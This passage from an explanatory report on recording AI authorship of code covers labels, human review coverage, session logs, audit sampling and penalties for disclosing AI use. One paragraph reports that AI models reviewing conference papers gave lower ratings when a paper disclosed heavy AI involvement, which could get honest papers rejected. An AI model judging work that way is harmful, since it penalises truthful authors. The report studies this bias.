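If a person had reviewed half of the lines, whoever wrote them, recording that would add another bit.

Recording more detail helps only if the detail affects a decision. The model's name matters for a recall, and it might also help an overseer decide what to review. In Liu and colleagues' data, the share of commits that introduced a problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. A plain "AI-written" label would hide this nearly twofold difference, though the difference may come from how people used the assistants rather than from the assistants themselves.

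A record of human review may be the most useful addition for directing reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried its `created-by-ai` label. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

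The AI label doesn't seem to have determined which changes people reviewed. After allowing for author, month and size, He and colleagues found no measurable difference in human review coverage between labelled pull requests and the rest. A label for "no person has reviewed this" would have marked 32% of pull requests, compared with 90% for the AI label. It would also have carried 0.90 bits of information, nearly twice as much as the AI label, and identified the code that most needed review.

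It is harder to record how closely a person directed the model. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) examined tests that Claude wrote for two open-source projects, Quay and AWX. The commits identified Claude but didn't include its instructions, so the researchers had to ask the developers. A Quay maintainer said Claude started from a ticket number and did most of the work on its own. The AWX developers didn't reply, so nobody outside the project knows how detailed their instructions were or how much of Claude's work they reviewed or rewrote.

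An overseer could use session logs to answer such questions without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic has used them to study how people direct Claude Code, in a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. For a single project, an overseer could use the log to assign a simple label such as "detailed specification", "short request" or "worked from a ticket", although somebody would have to define the boundaries between categories.

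### Sampling after an incident

Suppose the shop has traced its misaddressed parcels to `sort_orders`, which sorted names and addresses separately. The auditor now wants to know whether the same model made this kind of mistake elsewhere. She could work outwards from the faulty function:

1. Read everything else the model wrote in the same session, where it had the same instructions and had read the same files.
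2. Take a random sample of the model's other functions.
3. Take a separate random sample of unlabelled functions from the same period.

If she checks 300 of the model's functions at random and finds no similar mistake, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% have one. If 1% were faulty, the chance of missing them all would be only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A 1% fault rate would still mean 20 faulty functions in a set of 2,000, so finding no faults in the sample doesn't show that the whole set is free of them. The result also applies only to the set she sampled from. Without step 3, she would learn nothing about code that had lost its label or never had one.

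Session logs can also show the auditor mistakes that never reached a commit. Of the 15 that Leith found in the logs for Extractor, the project that Claude wrote entirely, eight were errors in the tests and four were errors in the program. In the other three cases, Claude had changed the program correctly without updating the tests. If the shop's logs showed the assistant repeatedly mismatching two lists and then correcting itself when a test failed, she would know to check functions that had no such test.

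### Penalties for disclosure

All of these uses depend on contributors and their tools reporting AI use, and people have reason not to report it. Butler and colleagues summarise thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even if only for proofreading. They also describe a study at a large Chinese technology company, by Gai and colleagues, in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI 9% less competent. Nearly all of that difference came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves.

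That may explain why Butler and colleagues found no penalty in their experiment at Microsoft, where 97.8% of participants used AI to write code. A newcomer to an open-source project can't count on such reviewers. The experiment rules out an average penalty as large as the one in the Chinese study, at least for the plain sentence about AI use that Butler and colleagues added to commit messages. They also note a warning from Gai's team that compulsory disclosure may harm groups who already face discrimination.

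AI reviewers can have biases of their own. Leysen's team took 150 of the conference papers, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI models review the different versions. They found no significant penalty for help with writing, code or research. But every model gave lower average ratings to versions with a statement that AI had done all the work, and three also gave significantly lower ratings to versions with a statement that AI was a research agent supervised by the authors. In a simulation where one of these models chose which papers to accept, a truthful "agent" statement could get a paper rejected. The significant penalties raised the rejection rate by 8 to 18 percentage points among papers that would otherwise have been accepted.

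Nobody has shown that AI code reviewers react the same way. If they do, the effect could be widespread, since about 84% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied received an automated review.

Reviewers can also be too lenient. At that company, the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The growing volume of work is a likelier cause than the label, because labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, though that measure would miss faults nobody had found yet.

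### Contributors and overseers

A contributor wants reviewers to judge her code on its merits, and may not want her manager to read her prompts. An overseer wants a complete record. These interests conflict less than they seem to, because penalizing disclosure leads people to disclose less, which makes the record less complete. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that, in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. In the recall example, if fear of a penalty cut the share of recorded lines from 80% to 50%, the company could find only 47.5% of the faulty model's code instead of 76%.

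Recording AI use without showing it to everyone can help protect both sides. Butler and colleagues suggest that designers of review tools should ask which facts about an author reviewers need to see. The shop's merge gate could read the label and call in the owner of a sensitive file, but hide the label from the colleague until she has given her verdict. A recall needs the model, session and line numbers, but not the developer's name. The shop could keep names and prompts locked unless an investigation required them.

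Hiding the label would disadvantage reviewers who make good use of it. One developer interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* thought the AI history would help them decide "which sections to look at more". Another didn't care where code came from as long as it worked and looked good. The shop could let reviewers open the history after a first reading, so they could form an unbiased first impression and then go back to the sections that worried them.
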